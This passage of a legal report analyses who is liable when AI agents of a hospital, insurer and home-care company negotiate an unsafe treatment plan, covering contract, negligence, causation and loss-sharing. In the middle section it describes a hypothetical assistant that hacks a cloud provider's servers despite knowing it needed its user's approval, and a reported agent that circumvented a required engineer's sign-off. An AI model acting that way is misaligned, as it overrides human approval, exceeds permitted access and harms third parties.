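Contracts can also divide risk very unevenly. IMDA's group feared that each company in the chain behind an agent would use disclaimers, terms that refuse responsibility for certain losses, to pass the risk along until it reached the user with the least bargaining power. A hospital might find that its agent's maker had warned in the small print that agents can behave unpredictably and had accepted no liability if they did.

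Some countries restrict these terms. Under Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, for example, a business cannot exclude its liability for personal injury caused by its own negligence. The Act gives weaker protection for financial losses between businesses, and the hospital's loss would be financial if it had to compensate the patient and then tried to recover the money from the maker.

### What the deal means for the patient

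The three owners in the home-infusion case are probably bound to one another by the treatment plan, if they meant it to be a contract. Under Article 7, each agent's acceptance would be its owner's act, and the lack of human review would not undo it. The hospital could hardly make that argument, since its physician approved the plan. *Quoine* would not help the owners either, because nobody set up an agent to exploit a mistake. The plan would probably stand even under Mance's test, because its danger appears only when someone reads the three cuts together, whereas a price 250 times the market rate is obviously wrong by itself.

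The patient is in a different position because of privity, which generally prevents an outsider from enforcing the owners' promises to one another. Privity also keeps a contract from binding outsiders, so the owners cannot use those promises to take away the patient's rights. If the hospital, the insurer and the home-care company agreed that none of them would be liable for a missed relapse, that term would not stop the patient from suing any of them. The attribution clause in the ELI draft likewise takes effect only between the parties.

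An indemnity between the owners also does not change the patient's claim. Suppose the home-care company had promised to cover any loss the hospital suffered from the nursing arrangements, and a court ordered the hospital to pay the patient €300,000. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the company. If the company were bankrupt, the hospital would still owe the patient the full sum and would bear the loss itself. But the patient would first have to establish that the hospital was liable, and the indemnity would not help with that.

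Many legal systems have exceptions to privity. Statutes in England and Singapore allow an outsider to enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit them, unless the parties intended otherwise. American courts also let intended beneficiaries enforce a contract. A patient could plausibly qualify, since a treatment plan is meant to benefit the patient.

Even so, the exception would achieve little in this case. It would let the patient enforce what the contract promised, but nobody broke the contract. The patient was injured by receiving exactly the care set out in the agreed plan.

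The patient's own contracts may be more useful. If the insurance policy covered all medically necessary days in hospital, the insurer may have broken it by refusing to pay for four of them. Attribution would make the refusal the insurer's act even if only its agent had made it. Under Article 10 of the Model Law, the insurer could not excuse a breach merely by saying that it had used an automated system. The patient would still have to prove that the four days were medically necessary and that losing them caused the harm. The claim would reach only the insurer, because the policy does not bind the home-care company.

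Outside these contracts, attribution establishes whose act each cut was, but not that the act was wrongful. Article 7 expressly leaves the legal consequences to other law, and UNCITRAL's guide describes attribution as usually a preliminary step towards deciding liability. Some proposals would make an owner liable for its agent's wrongs, as an employer is for an employee's. Without such a rule, the patient has to rely on a negligence claim.

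## Can every owner take reasonable care and harm still result?

A negligence claim succeeds only against someone who was careless. If the hospital, the insurer and the home-care company all took reasonable care, the claim fails and the patient bears the €300,000 loss. That can happen, but the home-infusion case is probably not an example, because at least the hospital could easily have guarded against the dangerous combination of cuts.

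### What the patient must prove

The patient has to establish four things against an owner:

- Duty: the owner had a legal obligation to take care not to injure the patient.
- Breach: the owner did less than a reasonable organisation in its position would have done.
- Causation: the breach caused the patient's loss.
- Remoteness: the loss was of a type that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

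IMDA's working group says these elements are broadly the same across common law countries. Singapore's courts decide whether a duty exists by asking whether harm was foreseeable, whether the relationship between the parties was close and direct enough, and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. Causation is difficult when several parties contribute to one loss, so this report assumes for now that each of the three cuts contributed to the late detection of the infection.

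The hospital's duty is the easiest to establish, because the patient was in its care. Its agent gave up the second blood test, and its physician approved the plan after reading one line about it. The hospital could argue that dropping one test was medically defensible. But its agent had first asked for the test, ten inpatient days and three nurse checks a day, which suggests someone at the hospital thought all three were prudent. The hospital might answer that opening requests in negotiations are always inflated.

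The home-care company also owes a duty to patients it agrees to look after. It would say it relied on the hospital's judgment that this patient was fit to go home. Such reliance is normally reasonable, but the plan its agent accepted showed an early discharge and no second test, and both made frequent visits more important.

The insurer has the best chance of avoiding liability, because it neither examined nor treated the patient. It had a contract with the patient to pay for care, and a court might treat the case as a contract dispute. The insurer could also argue that refusing to pay for four days of care did not stop the hospital from providing them. The patient would reply that the insurer was deciding about one known person and that its refusal would obviously lead to an earlier discharge.

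For all three, breach depends on how the owner's staff chose, instructed and supervised the agent.

### The assistant that broke into a cloud provider

IMDA's group tested the law of negligence on an invented case about a user called Alice. She has a personal assistant agent from Company Y and lets it read a document, stored by cloud provider Z, that contains her personal and credit card details. She tells the agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action. She later instructs it to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight.

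At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document, which prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files. Some of those customers have their identities stolen. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the hack needed Alice's approval, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

The group then listed what each party controlled and what reasonable care might have required of it.

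| Party | What it controls | What care might have required |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and built-in safeguards | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosing its known weaknesses |
| Tool provider | How the browser tool works and who can use it | Possibly blocking sites known to be harmful |
| Company Y | The assistant's design, tools and approval features | Testing for unsafe behaviour, building in human approval and disclosing remaining risks |
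| Alice | Instructions, monitoring and approvals | Telling the agent to check with her, as she did, and perhaps watching it work |
| Cloud provider Z | Little in the agent, but it runs the servers | Industry-standard security, which it had |

None of the parties in the table obviously failed. The tool did exactly what the agent told it to. Y had warned users that the agent might act unexpectedly, and the group found it hard to say what more specific warning a general-purpose agent should carry. Some members proposed judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", for whom constant monitoring would be a heavy burden. The group accepted that every party might have taken reasonable care and the hack could still have happened.

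A hospital could not expect the same leniency as Alice. In a working list of who controls what, the group said that organisations that deploy agents control the agents' permissions, added safeguards, instructions about the setting and procedures for human oversight. These organisations can make mistakes such as using an agent for the wrong job or failing to test or monitor it.

Alice can also point out that her agent ignored her instructions, whereas the agents in the home-infusion case obeyed theirs, so any fault there is more likely to lie in the instructions. A duty of care is also easier to establish in the home-infusion case, because the treatment plan concerned a single patient whom all three owners could identify. The group doubted that Y's relationship with Z, or with Z's other customers, was close enough to create a duty, because if it were, Y might owe a duty to the whole world.

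### Foreseeing the injury but not the route to it

The owners usually cannot show that the harm was too remote by arguing that nobody could have foreseen three agents each removing a different safeguard. Courts ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable and generally ignore how it came about.

IMDA's group cited *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 decision of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Workers had left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned an eight-year-old boy. His claim succeeded because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. The group applied the same reasoning to a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company using it might not foresee theft, but it would foresee that a trading agent could cause financial losses.

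In the home-infusion case, the type of harm is a returning infection that nurses and doctors catch too late. Blood tests and nurse checks exist partly to prevent this, so the owners can hardly call it unforeseeable.

How the harm happened still matters when a court decides whether there was a breach. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection writes in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that a defendant breaches its duty when its conduct creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. The insurer could concede that infections sometimes return and still argue that a six-day stay added little risk as long as the patient had a second test and three checks a day. The patient would then have to show that the insurer should also have allowed for the loss of those safeguards.

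Agents are known to be unpredictable, and lawyers disagree about what follows from that. Some members of IMDA's group thought that anyone who builds or uses an agent could be taken to have foreseen unexpected behaviour and accepted the risk. They noted that an agent's degree of autonomy is a design choice. But the group also recognised that "something unexpected will happen" does not describe a type of harm. If expecting the unexpected were enough to make a loss foreseeable, almost every loss would qualify and the remoteness test would exclude almost nothing.

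Known unpredictability is more useful as a reason to take precautions. One member described a real agent that needed approval from a company's head of engineering before it could release a software fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the restriction. Alice's agent also went ahead because it could not reach the person whose approval it needed. A company that knows of such incidents should plan for approvers being unavailable, even if it cannot predict what the agent will do instead. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may go further and treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. That would be unfair to an owner whose precautions were sensible but failed.

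### Is it careless to set no limit on the whole plan?

The hospital could have instructed its agent to ask a clinician before accepting any plan that removed more than one of the safeguards the medical team requested. This would have stopped the talks before the patient went home with so little protection. The instruction would have been easy to write, and the agent could have followed it because it had the complete plan before accepting it.

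The omission looks worse when the software is compared with human staff. Suppose the hospital had sent an administrator to negotiate, with authority to trade away tests and days in hospital and no duty to consult a doctor about the result. If the patient were injured, most courts would readily find the hospital careless. The hospital should be held to the same standard when it uses software instead.

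The owners' main defence is that nobody can list every dangerous combination of terms in advance, even if the instruction that would have prevented an accident is easy to think of afterwards. IMDA's group similarly noted that developers could always have specified an agent's behaviour in more detail, but that it is unclear how much detail the law should demand.

This defence is weaker against a general rule than against a list, because the hospital's agent would only need to count how many safeguards had been removed, not identify which combinations are dangerous. The rule's main drawback is the time it would take from clinicians. If most negotiations removed two safeguards, doctors would spend much of the day answering the agent's questions, and the hospital might reasonably raise the threshold or limit the rule to serious infections. A hospital that had considered this and chosen a threshold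 would be in a much better position than one that had set no limit.

The argument is weaker against the other owners. The home-care company employs nurses, so it could have told its agent to ask one before offering a single daily visit to a patient discharged early. The insurer can say that judging the safety of the whole plan is the treating team's job. But if its agent was allowed to reject inpatient days as medically unnecessary, the insurer had already taken on some medical judgment, and it is fair to ask whether the agent considered what care would replace those days.

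The hospital therefore probably breached its duty of care by setting no limit on the combined outcome. The home-care company arguably did too, but the insurer perhaps did not. No court appears to have decided this question for negotiating agents. Experiments such as those by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which teams of agents often failed to check their combined work, will make it harder for owners to say they had no warning.

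Slightly different facts would leave nobody at fault. Suppose all three agents had sensible limits, a hospital doctor read the full plan, and the plan followed current medical guidelines. Every owner could then have taken reasonable care, even if the infection returned and was missed at the single daily visit. IMDA's group regarded whether the victim should bear such a loss as a policy question. Strict liability would be one way to shift the loss to someone else.

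### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not use the defence that the AI caused it autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added this rule to the state's Civil Code. The rule covers makers as well as owners.

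The law was a precaution, because no court had tested this defence, according to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) gives a Canadian example in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

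AB 316 does not make anyone liable without fault. The Assembly's analysis describes a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars without properly testing it on road closures. A car using the software accelerates at a closure and hits a pedestrian. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the AI "decided" to accelerate, but the pedestrian still has to prove that the testing or design was careless.

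The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that an earlier version of the bill would keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The legislature responded in September 2025 with a clause that expressly allows evidence on all three. Defendants can no longer use the AI's autonomy as a defence, but they may still be able to argue that they could not have foreseen what it would do. The Assembly's analysis makes this distinction less clear, because it describes the bill as an attempt to shut out the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably, but also lists foreseeability among the matters a defendant can still raise.

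The line is even harder to draw when several companies' agents interact. If California law applied to the home-infusion case, the hospital could not blame its own agent's autonomy, but it could present evidence that the insurer was at fault for cutting the stay. It is less clear whether the hospital could argue that the insurer's agent had behaved unpredictably, without alleging any fault by the insurer. The ban seems to cover AI that the defendant developed, modified or used, and a hospital probably does not "use" another company's agent by negotiating with it. Each of the three owners might therefore try to blame the other two owners' agents, which is close to the excuse that the legislature meant to abolish. TechNet complained that the bill lacked guidance on how courts should compare fault among several parties, and the final text still lacks it.

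AB 316 would also do little for the patient, because none of the owners needs the autonomy defence. Each can say truthfully that its agent did as instructed and that the instructions were reasonable. The patient would still need evidence of carelessness.

Federal law may change, but the current proposals focus on developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could commit what would be a crime for a human, "yet no one could be liable under current law". A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they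 had taken reasonable care. As Stanciuc describes them, neither proposal deals with owners whose agents reach a harmful agreement.

### Can responsibility disappear?

Philosophers have asked whether a group's decision can leave nobody to blame, which is separate from whether anyone was negligent. The problem of many hands concerns identifying who is responsible, which Dennis Thompson in 1980 called difficult "even in principle".

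In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may follow rules its maker never wrote and its operator cannot predict. Matthias concluded that neither can then fairly be blamed for what it does.

The home-infusion case is mainly a problem of many hands. Nobody chose the agents' individual offers, but they stayed within limits the owners had set and could have tightened. Alice's case is closer to a responsibility gap, because her agent did something she had tried to prevent.

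Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argued that Thompson and another philosopher, Philip Pettit, had been too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility. In later work, Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, set out when such shortfalls can occur. They hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if three conditions are met:

- Agency: the person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
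- Causal contribution: the person's conduct passes the NESS test, meaning that it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for that feature.
- Avoidance: the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to that feature.

A responsibility void exists when nobody meets all three conditions for being responsible for some feature of the outcome. In one example, two friends plan to meet but forget to say whether at Grand Central Station or Café Central. Each place is equally likely, so whichever one a friend picks, the chance of missing the other is one half. They go to different places, but neither is responsible for the failed meeting, because neither had an option with a better chance of success.

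Braham and van Hees's main theorem is about decision procedures with at least three possible outcomes. A procedure is complete if it can never produce a void, and uniform if everyone who is responsible for any feature of the outcome is always responsible for exactly the same features. They prove that a procedure can be both complete and uniform only if it has a dictator, someone who can force any outcome regardless of what the others do.

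Without a dictator, a procedure must therefore allow either voids or fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee is tied between Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favor of Ben. Alice and Ben study social choice theory, but Charlie does not. Anyone who backed Alice is responsible for the job going to a social choice theorist, but not for it going to a man.

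The theorem assumes that the participants are individual people who know the relevant facts about the decision, and that all their available options are reasonable. It also treats almost any set of possible outcomes as a feature that someone might be responsible for. It guarantees a void or fragmentation for at least one combination of choices, but not necessarily for all of them.

The treatment negotiation meets some of the theorem's conditions. If each of the three safeguards is either kept or cut, there are eight possible plans, and no owner could impose a plan on the other two. But the owners are organisations, and AI agents do not clearly meet the agency condition. The theorem applies only if we treat each owner as a single person who knew how the talks worked, even though no staff followed them.

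Even then, the theorem would not show that this negotiation produced a void, and the three conditions suggest it did not. Unlike the friends, each owner had a safer option. The insurer could have paid for more days, the hospital could have kept the test, and the home-care company could have offered more visits. If each cut was a cause of the late detection, all three owners are responsible for it. If an owner could reasonably have rejected the finished plan, it is also responsible for all three cuts. If refusing would have left the patient without any home care, it may be responsible only for its own cut.

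The owners could still claim what Braham and van Hees call an epistemic void, which arises when everyone has a justified but false belief that the bad outcome is impossible. Each owner would have to show that it was justified in believing the other two safeguards could not be lost. This claim is hard to accept from owners that had let their own agents bargain safeguards away.

Pettit's best-known example is closer to the home-infusion case. A committee votes on several questions separately, and the majority answers together produce a verdict that every member opposes. Pettit held that no member is responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that members could have blocked the verdict by voting against their own opinion on one question. *The problem of no hands* accepts this reply for Pettit's example but finds that responsibility voids can still arise under other procedures that combine votes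 on separate criteria. The negotiating agents had a simpler option than voting insincerely, since each could reject the complete plan. If the platform had fixed each term as soon as the agents agreed on it, with no vote on the whole plan, its designer might share the responsibility.

### Is choosing to use an agent enough?

Another reply to Matthias is that someone always decides to put the agent to work. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar view through Promise Theory, a model of cooperation in which nobody can make promises on another's behalf. Whoever receives an offer is free to refuse it and so is responsible for accepting it. Burgess holds that an agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and that the end user has final responsibility for deciding to use the service.

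On this view, all three owners are responsible for the treatment plan because all three agents accepted it. The point about end users applies to Alice, who chose her assistant, but not to the patient, who chose none of the agents.

The reply does not work when an agent has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. The paper suggests that courts could treat such an agent like a ship, which courts can seize and sell under maritime law to pay a claim. The agents of a hospital, an insurer and a home-care company are unlikely to raise this problem.

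Blaming owners for choosing to deploy an agent treats careful and careless owners alike. A hospital that tested its agent, limited what it could trade away and had a doctor read the plan made the same choice to deploy as one that did none of these things. Failing to set limits is a better ground for blame because the owner could have acted differently, as the avoidance condition requires. It also fits negligence law, under which the decision to use an agent is a breach only if a reasonable owner would not have used one for that job.

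## Which owner caused the harm, and how is the loss divided?

Suppose a court finds that the hospital, the insurer and the home-care company were all careless when their agents made the three cuts. The patient still has to prove that this carelessness caused the infection to be detected late. How hard that is depends on how many of the three safeguards would have been needed to catch the relapse in time, a medical question that the home-infusion case leaves open.

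### Version A: the harm required all three cuts

Suppose the agents cut three safeguards, any one of which would have caught the relapse. If the patient had still been in hospital on day eight, staff would have noticed the infection return. A second blood test would have shown that it had never fully cleared, and a nurse calling three times a day would have spotted the fever.

Courts usually decide causation with the but-for test, under which careless conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In Version A, all three cuts are but-for causes. Restoring the four hospital days would have saved the patient, and so would restoring the test or the nurse checks.

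A harm can have several but-for causes, as Kafker (2021) explained for Massachusetts's highest court in *Doull v. Foster*. Laura Doull's family had sued a nurse practitioner who failed to diagnose blood clots in Doull's lungs, and argued that the but-for test was unsuitable where a harm had several possible causes. Kafker replied that the number of but-for causes has no limit, and that a defendant need only be one of them. According to *Premises Liability* (2024), a model instruction for Massachusetts juries, the defendant's negligence need not be the largest cause either. The home-care company therefore could not escape liability by showing that the early discharge mattered more than its missing nurse checks.

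Doull's family still lost. The jury found the nurse practitioner negligent but decided the negligence had not caused the harm, apparently because it believed an expert who said an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing. The three owners would have the same defence if the infection would have done as much damage however early someone noticed it.

The but-for test requires a judgment about what would have happened instead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that this is often vague. Negotiation makes it vaguer because agents react to one another. If the insurer's agent had allowed ten days in hospital, the home-care company's agent might have offered no daily checks. A court would probably simplify the question by taking the agreed plan and restoring one safeguard at a time. An expert could also rerun the agents with different instructions,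 but if the agents behave differently on each run, the result would be only a probability.

### Version B: any two cuts were enough

Now suppose that catching the relapse required at least two safeguards. For example, a nurse might have dismissed a slight fever unless a blood test had already raised concern. Any two of the agents' three cuts would then have been enough to cause the harm.

None of the three owners is a but-for cause. If the insurer had paid for all ten days, the infection would still have gone unnoticed because the test and the extra checks had also been cut. The hospital and the home-care company can say the same of their own cuts. If only two owners had been careless, both would have been but-for causes, so it is perverse that a third owner's carelessness excuses everyone.

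The NESS test, which Braham and van Hees use for moral responsibility, avoids this problem because a cut need only be necessary to one sufficient set of conditions. Apart from background conditions such as the infection itself, Version B has three such sets:

- the short stay and the missing test
- the short stay and the reduced nurse checks
- the missing test and the reduced nurse checks

Each cut belongs to two of these pairs, and neither pair would be sufficient without it, so all three cuts are causes. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed this test in 1985. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do once they know about it.

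American courts have an exception to the but-for test that serves a similar purpose. Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, reproduced by Open Casebook, sets out this rule on multiple sufficient causes. The Restatements are influential summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute (ALI), an organisation of lawyers, judges and academics. Under section 27, when several acts occur, each counts as a factual cause if it would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others. In the usual illustration, two campers each carelessly fail to put out a campfire. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed by itself, so both campers' carelessness counts as a cause.

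Version B does not quite fit this rule, because no cut would have caused the harm alone. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2009) read the exception more broadly in *June v. Union Carbide*, a case about radiation in a Colorado milling town. The court accepted that conduct could qualify if it would have caused the harm "either alone or with other factors", although the residents lost for lack of evidence. Each cut in Version B meets that standard. Kafker was more cautious in *Doull* and treated sets of causes only as an aid to thinking about but-for causation. The Massachusetts jury instruction covers causes that are each sufficient without the others. A patient with a Version B claim might therefore do better in Colorado than in Massachusetts.

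The owners could also argue that they merely failed to protect the patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts allow claims when any two of three harmful acts would have been enough to cause the harm. But they mostly reject claims over omissions when the harm would have happened even if one party had done its duty. In a common example, a rental car has badly maintained brakes, and its driver hits a pedestrian without trying to stop. Repairing the brakes alone would not have saved the pedestrian, and neither would pressing the pedal alone. The three cuts look much like omissions, since the patient is complaining about care that nobody provided. A court might instead see the cuts as acts that removed a protection, but according to the encyclopedia, such claims usually fail for the same reason.

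This distinction is hard to defend here, because one camper's carelessness should not excuse the other's, and one organisation's neglect of a patient should not excuse another's. But the distinction makes Version B riskier for the patient than it appears under the NESS test.

The patient has a stronger argument if an owner was careless in accepting the whole plan. Each agent had to accept the final plan, so a refusal by any of them would have stopped it, even in Version B. If the hospital had required a clinician's approval for any plan with more than one cut, the clinician could have insisted on keeping two safeguards. The lack of such a rule would then be a but-for cause, even though the missing test is not. The hospital might reply that the clinician would have approved the plan anyway, as its physician did, but that would do little to show that the hospital was careful.

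Version B is even harder if only the hospital was careless, because the blameless cuts by the insurer and the home-care company would have caused the harm without the hospital's contribution. *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* (Kohn, 2022) describes the leading American case, *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), in which sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin. The railway was liable even though the other fire would have burned the plaintiff's property anyway.

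When Kohn wrote, the ALI was debating whether to abandon that rule when the other cause is innocent. Supporters of the change thought it unfair to make a defendant pay for harm that would have happened without any wrongdoing. Kohn worried that, for example, a nursing home that carelessly exposed a resident to COVID-19 could escape liability if another resident, who could not understand the danger because of a brain injury, also exposed that person. The law is clearer when both causes are wrongful. According to Sebok's *Damages*, a later part of the Restatement makes both parties liable for all or part of the damages.

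### Version C: nobody can tell whose agent made the mistake

In Version C, the agents agree on three nurse checks a day, but the final plan lists only one. Each agent rewrote the draft before passing it on, and one of them got the number wrong, but nobody can tell which. The missing checks alone cause the late detection.

The patient normally has to show that a particular defendant probably caused the harm. If the three agents are equally likely to have made the mistake, the chance for each is one in three, so all three claims fail. Courts have relaxed this requirement in several well-known cases, but none fits Version C very well.

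In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns toward a companion, Charles Summers. A pellet hit Summers in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired that pellet. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury.

A 2005 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* set out conditions for shifting the burden of proof in this way. The plaintiff must sue all the parties involved and show that each one's wrongful conduct exposed the plaintiff to a risk of harm. The plaintiff must also show that at least one of them caused the harm, and have no reasonable way to prove which. Kohn notes that courts reserve this approach for cases in which no more than one party can have caused the harm. It would therefore not help in Version B.

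Both hunters wronged Summers by firing towards him, and only luck determined whose pellet hit. In Version C, however, two of the three agents copied the number correctly. If their owners did nothing else wrong, shifting the burden of proof would make two innocent organisations pay for a third's mistake because they could not prove their innocence. Even the third owner may have been careful, since a well-tested agent can make an error.

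The patient could look for a failure that all three owners shared, such as not having their agents compare the final plan with the terms agreed earlier. If any one of the owners could have caught the mistake by checking, and each had a duty to check, then each failure to check is a but-for cause. The case then resembles Version A, and the patient no longer needs to rely on *Summers*.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved many more possible culprits. Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

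A court could adapt market-share liability to the three owners by using error rates in place of market shares. If tests showed that the hospital's agent garbled numbers twice as often as each of the other two, the hospital would pay €150,000 and the insurer and the home-care company €75,000 each. Over thousands of negotiations, each owner would pay for roughly the harm its own agent caused. But in any single case, two owners would pay for a mistake their agents had not made. The DES makers were easier to group together because they had all sold the same allegedly harmful drug.

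English law has a similar exception. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had wrongly exposed them to it. Scientists could not determine which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords held each employer liable because each had materially increased the risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied this rule to a single negligent employer, even though the worker had also inhaled asbestos from the general environment. The rule can therefore apply even if no one was at fault for the other exposure, but the claimant must still show that the defendant breached a duty, and in Version C the patient cannot show which owner did.

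*Causation in personal injury after (and before) Sienkiewicz* (2018) recommends the NESS test for asbestos cases in which there was more than enough exposure to cause the disease. The test would not help here, because only one agent's mistake contributed to the harm and the patient could not identify which agent made it.

Under section 830 of the German Civil Code, people who jointly commit a wrong are each responsible for the damage. The same is true if several people were involved and nobody can establish whose act caused it. Section 840 makes them jointly liable. But when causation can't be proved, German courts require each participant's conduct to have been wrongful in every other respect, so section 830 has the same weakness as *Summers* when only one agent's owner was at fault.

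### When does a negotiation count as acting together?

The patient could avoid much of this difficulty by proving concerted action, which makes people liable for a wrong they committed together. Two drivers who race on a public road can both be liable even if only one hits a pedestrian. Kohn explains that a defendant who encouraged someone else's wrong can be liable even if the harm could have happened without that encouragement. This would solve the causation problem in Version B. It could also help in Version C, but only if the error was part of a shared wrong, which an accidental slip would not be.

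Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes the American rule in section 876 of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts. It covers someone who

- acts under a common design with the wrongdoer,
- substantially assists or encourages another's breach of duty, or
- substantially assists a wrongful result while breaching a separate duty of their own.

The three owners did have a common plan, but it was to treat a patient at home, which is lawful. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting jointly rather than in parallel. In this account, the participants intend to do something together, and each one's plan depends on the other's part. They respond to each other, stay committed to the activity, and know all this about one another. Yao uses these conditions to examine how a person works with an AI agent, but they are also useful for comparing owners. The three owners intended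 to agree on a treatment plan, and their agents responded to each other's offers, but nothing suggests that the owners shared an intention to leave the patient unprotected.

Different facts could show such an intention. If staff at the three organisations had agreed beforehand to cut every plan to a fixed price, knowing that this would sometimes endanger patients, the agents would be carrying out a common design. The case would be nearly as strong if the hospital knew that the insurer was refusing days the patient plainly needed and gave up the blood test to help hide it. If only the agents knew this, a court would face the question that *Quoine* left open, whether an agent's knowledge counts as its owner's.

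Breach of a separate duty is the most promising ground on the original facts. If each owner carelessly accepted the plan, it breached its own duty to the patient and helped put the other two cuts into effect. But a court would probably hesitate to accept this argument, because almost any careless party to a contract helps the others perform it. Ordinary bargaining between opposed parties should not count as concerted action merely because it ends in an agreement.

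### Who pays if the home-care company is insolvent?

Suppose all three owners are liable in equal shares. Under several liability, each owes the patient only €100,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the full €300,000 loss from any one of them, but cannot collect more than that in total.

An owner that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others through a claim called contribution. If the patient collects everything from the hospital, the hospital can claim €100,000 each from the insurer and the home-care company. Unlike an indemnity agreed in advance, contribution does not require a contract. But the hospital has to pay first and bear the cost of pursuing the others.

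The choice of rule matters most when somebody cannot pay. The table assumes that the home-care company is insolvent and uninsured, and that the hospital and the insurer split its unpaid share equally whenever the patient can collect it from them, as they would under section 426 of the German Civil Code.

| Rule | Hospital's final cost | Insurer's final cost | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €100,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
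| Joint and several liability | €150,000 | €150,000 | €300,000 |
| Joint and several for €200,000 of financial loss, several for €100,000 of pain and suffering | €133,333 | €133,333 | €266,667 |

The bottom row follows California's general approach, under which joint and several liability covers economic losses such as medical bills but not pain and suffering. Oregon compromises differently, under a statute cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving AI. Each defendant there is liable only for its own share, but a court can reallocate a share that the plaintiff cannot collect. Some parties are exempt from this reallocation. If neither the hospital nor the insurer were exempt, each would end up paying €150,000.

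Joint and several liability can be harsh. A hospital with a small part of the fault might have to pay for everything because it is the only defendant with money. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) explains that courts consider more than blame when they impose liability. They also have to decide who bears the risk that a wrongdoer cannot pay. Several liability places that risk on the patient.

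In the home-infusion case, the hospital and the insurer are better placed than the patient to bear this risk, because they can check whether a home-care company is insured before letting their agents deal with it. The patient took no part in the negotiation. Several liability would give the hospital and the insurer less reason to check. But joint and several liability might make them avoid small home-care companies, which could leave some patients with no home care.

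The outcome also depends on who is liable. The insurer may owe the patient no duty of care, in which case the hospital generally cannot claim contribution from it. With the home-care company insolvent, the hospital would then bear the full €300,000 under joint and several liability. Under several liability with two equal shares, the patient would receive only €150,000.

Gabison and Xian expect courts to favor joint and several liability when they cannot separate the effects of several agents. Under that rule, the patient doesn't have to argue about each owner's share of the loss, but the owners still will when one of them seeks contribution from the others.

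### Dividing the loss with the Shapley value

Some cuts may matter more than others, so equal shares may be wrong even when three owners make one cut each. One way to measure each cut's effect is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The calculation applies the three cuts to the original plan one at a time and records how much harm each one adds. A party's Shapley value is the average harm its cut adds over every possible order.

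In Version A, the harm occurs only when the third cut is added. Each cut comes third in two of the six possible orders, so each owner's share is one third, or €100,000. In Version B, the harm occurs when the second cut is added. Each cut also comes second in two of the six orders, so the shares are the same. The Shapley value therefore gives every owner a share in Version B, even though no cut passes the but-for test.

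In Version D, the hospital's cut matters more. Suppose the missing blood test contributes 2 points towards late detection and each of the other cuts contributes 1. The harm occurs when the total reaches 3. The six orders are as follows.

| Order in which the cuts join | Running total | Cut that triggers the harm |
|---|---|---|
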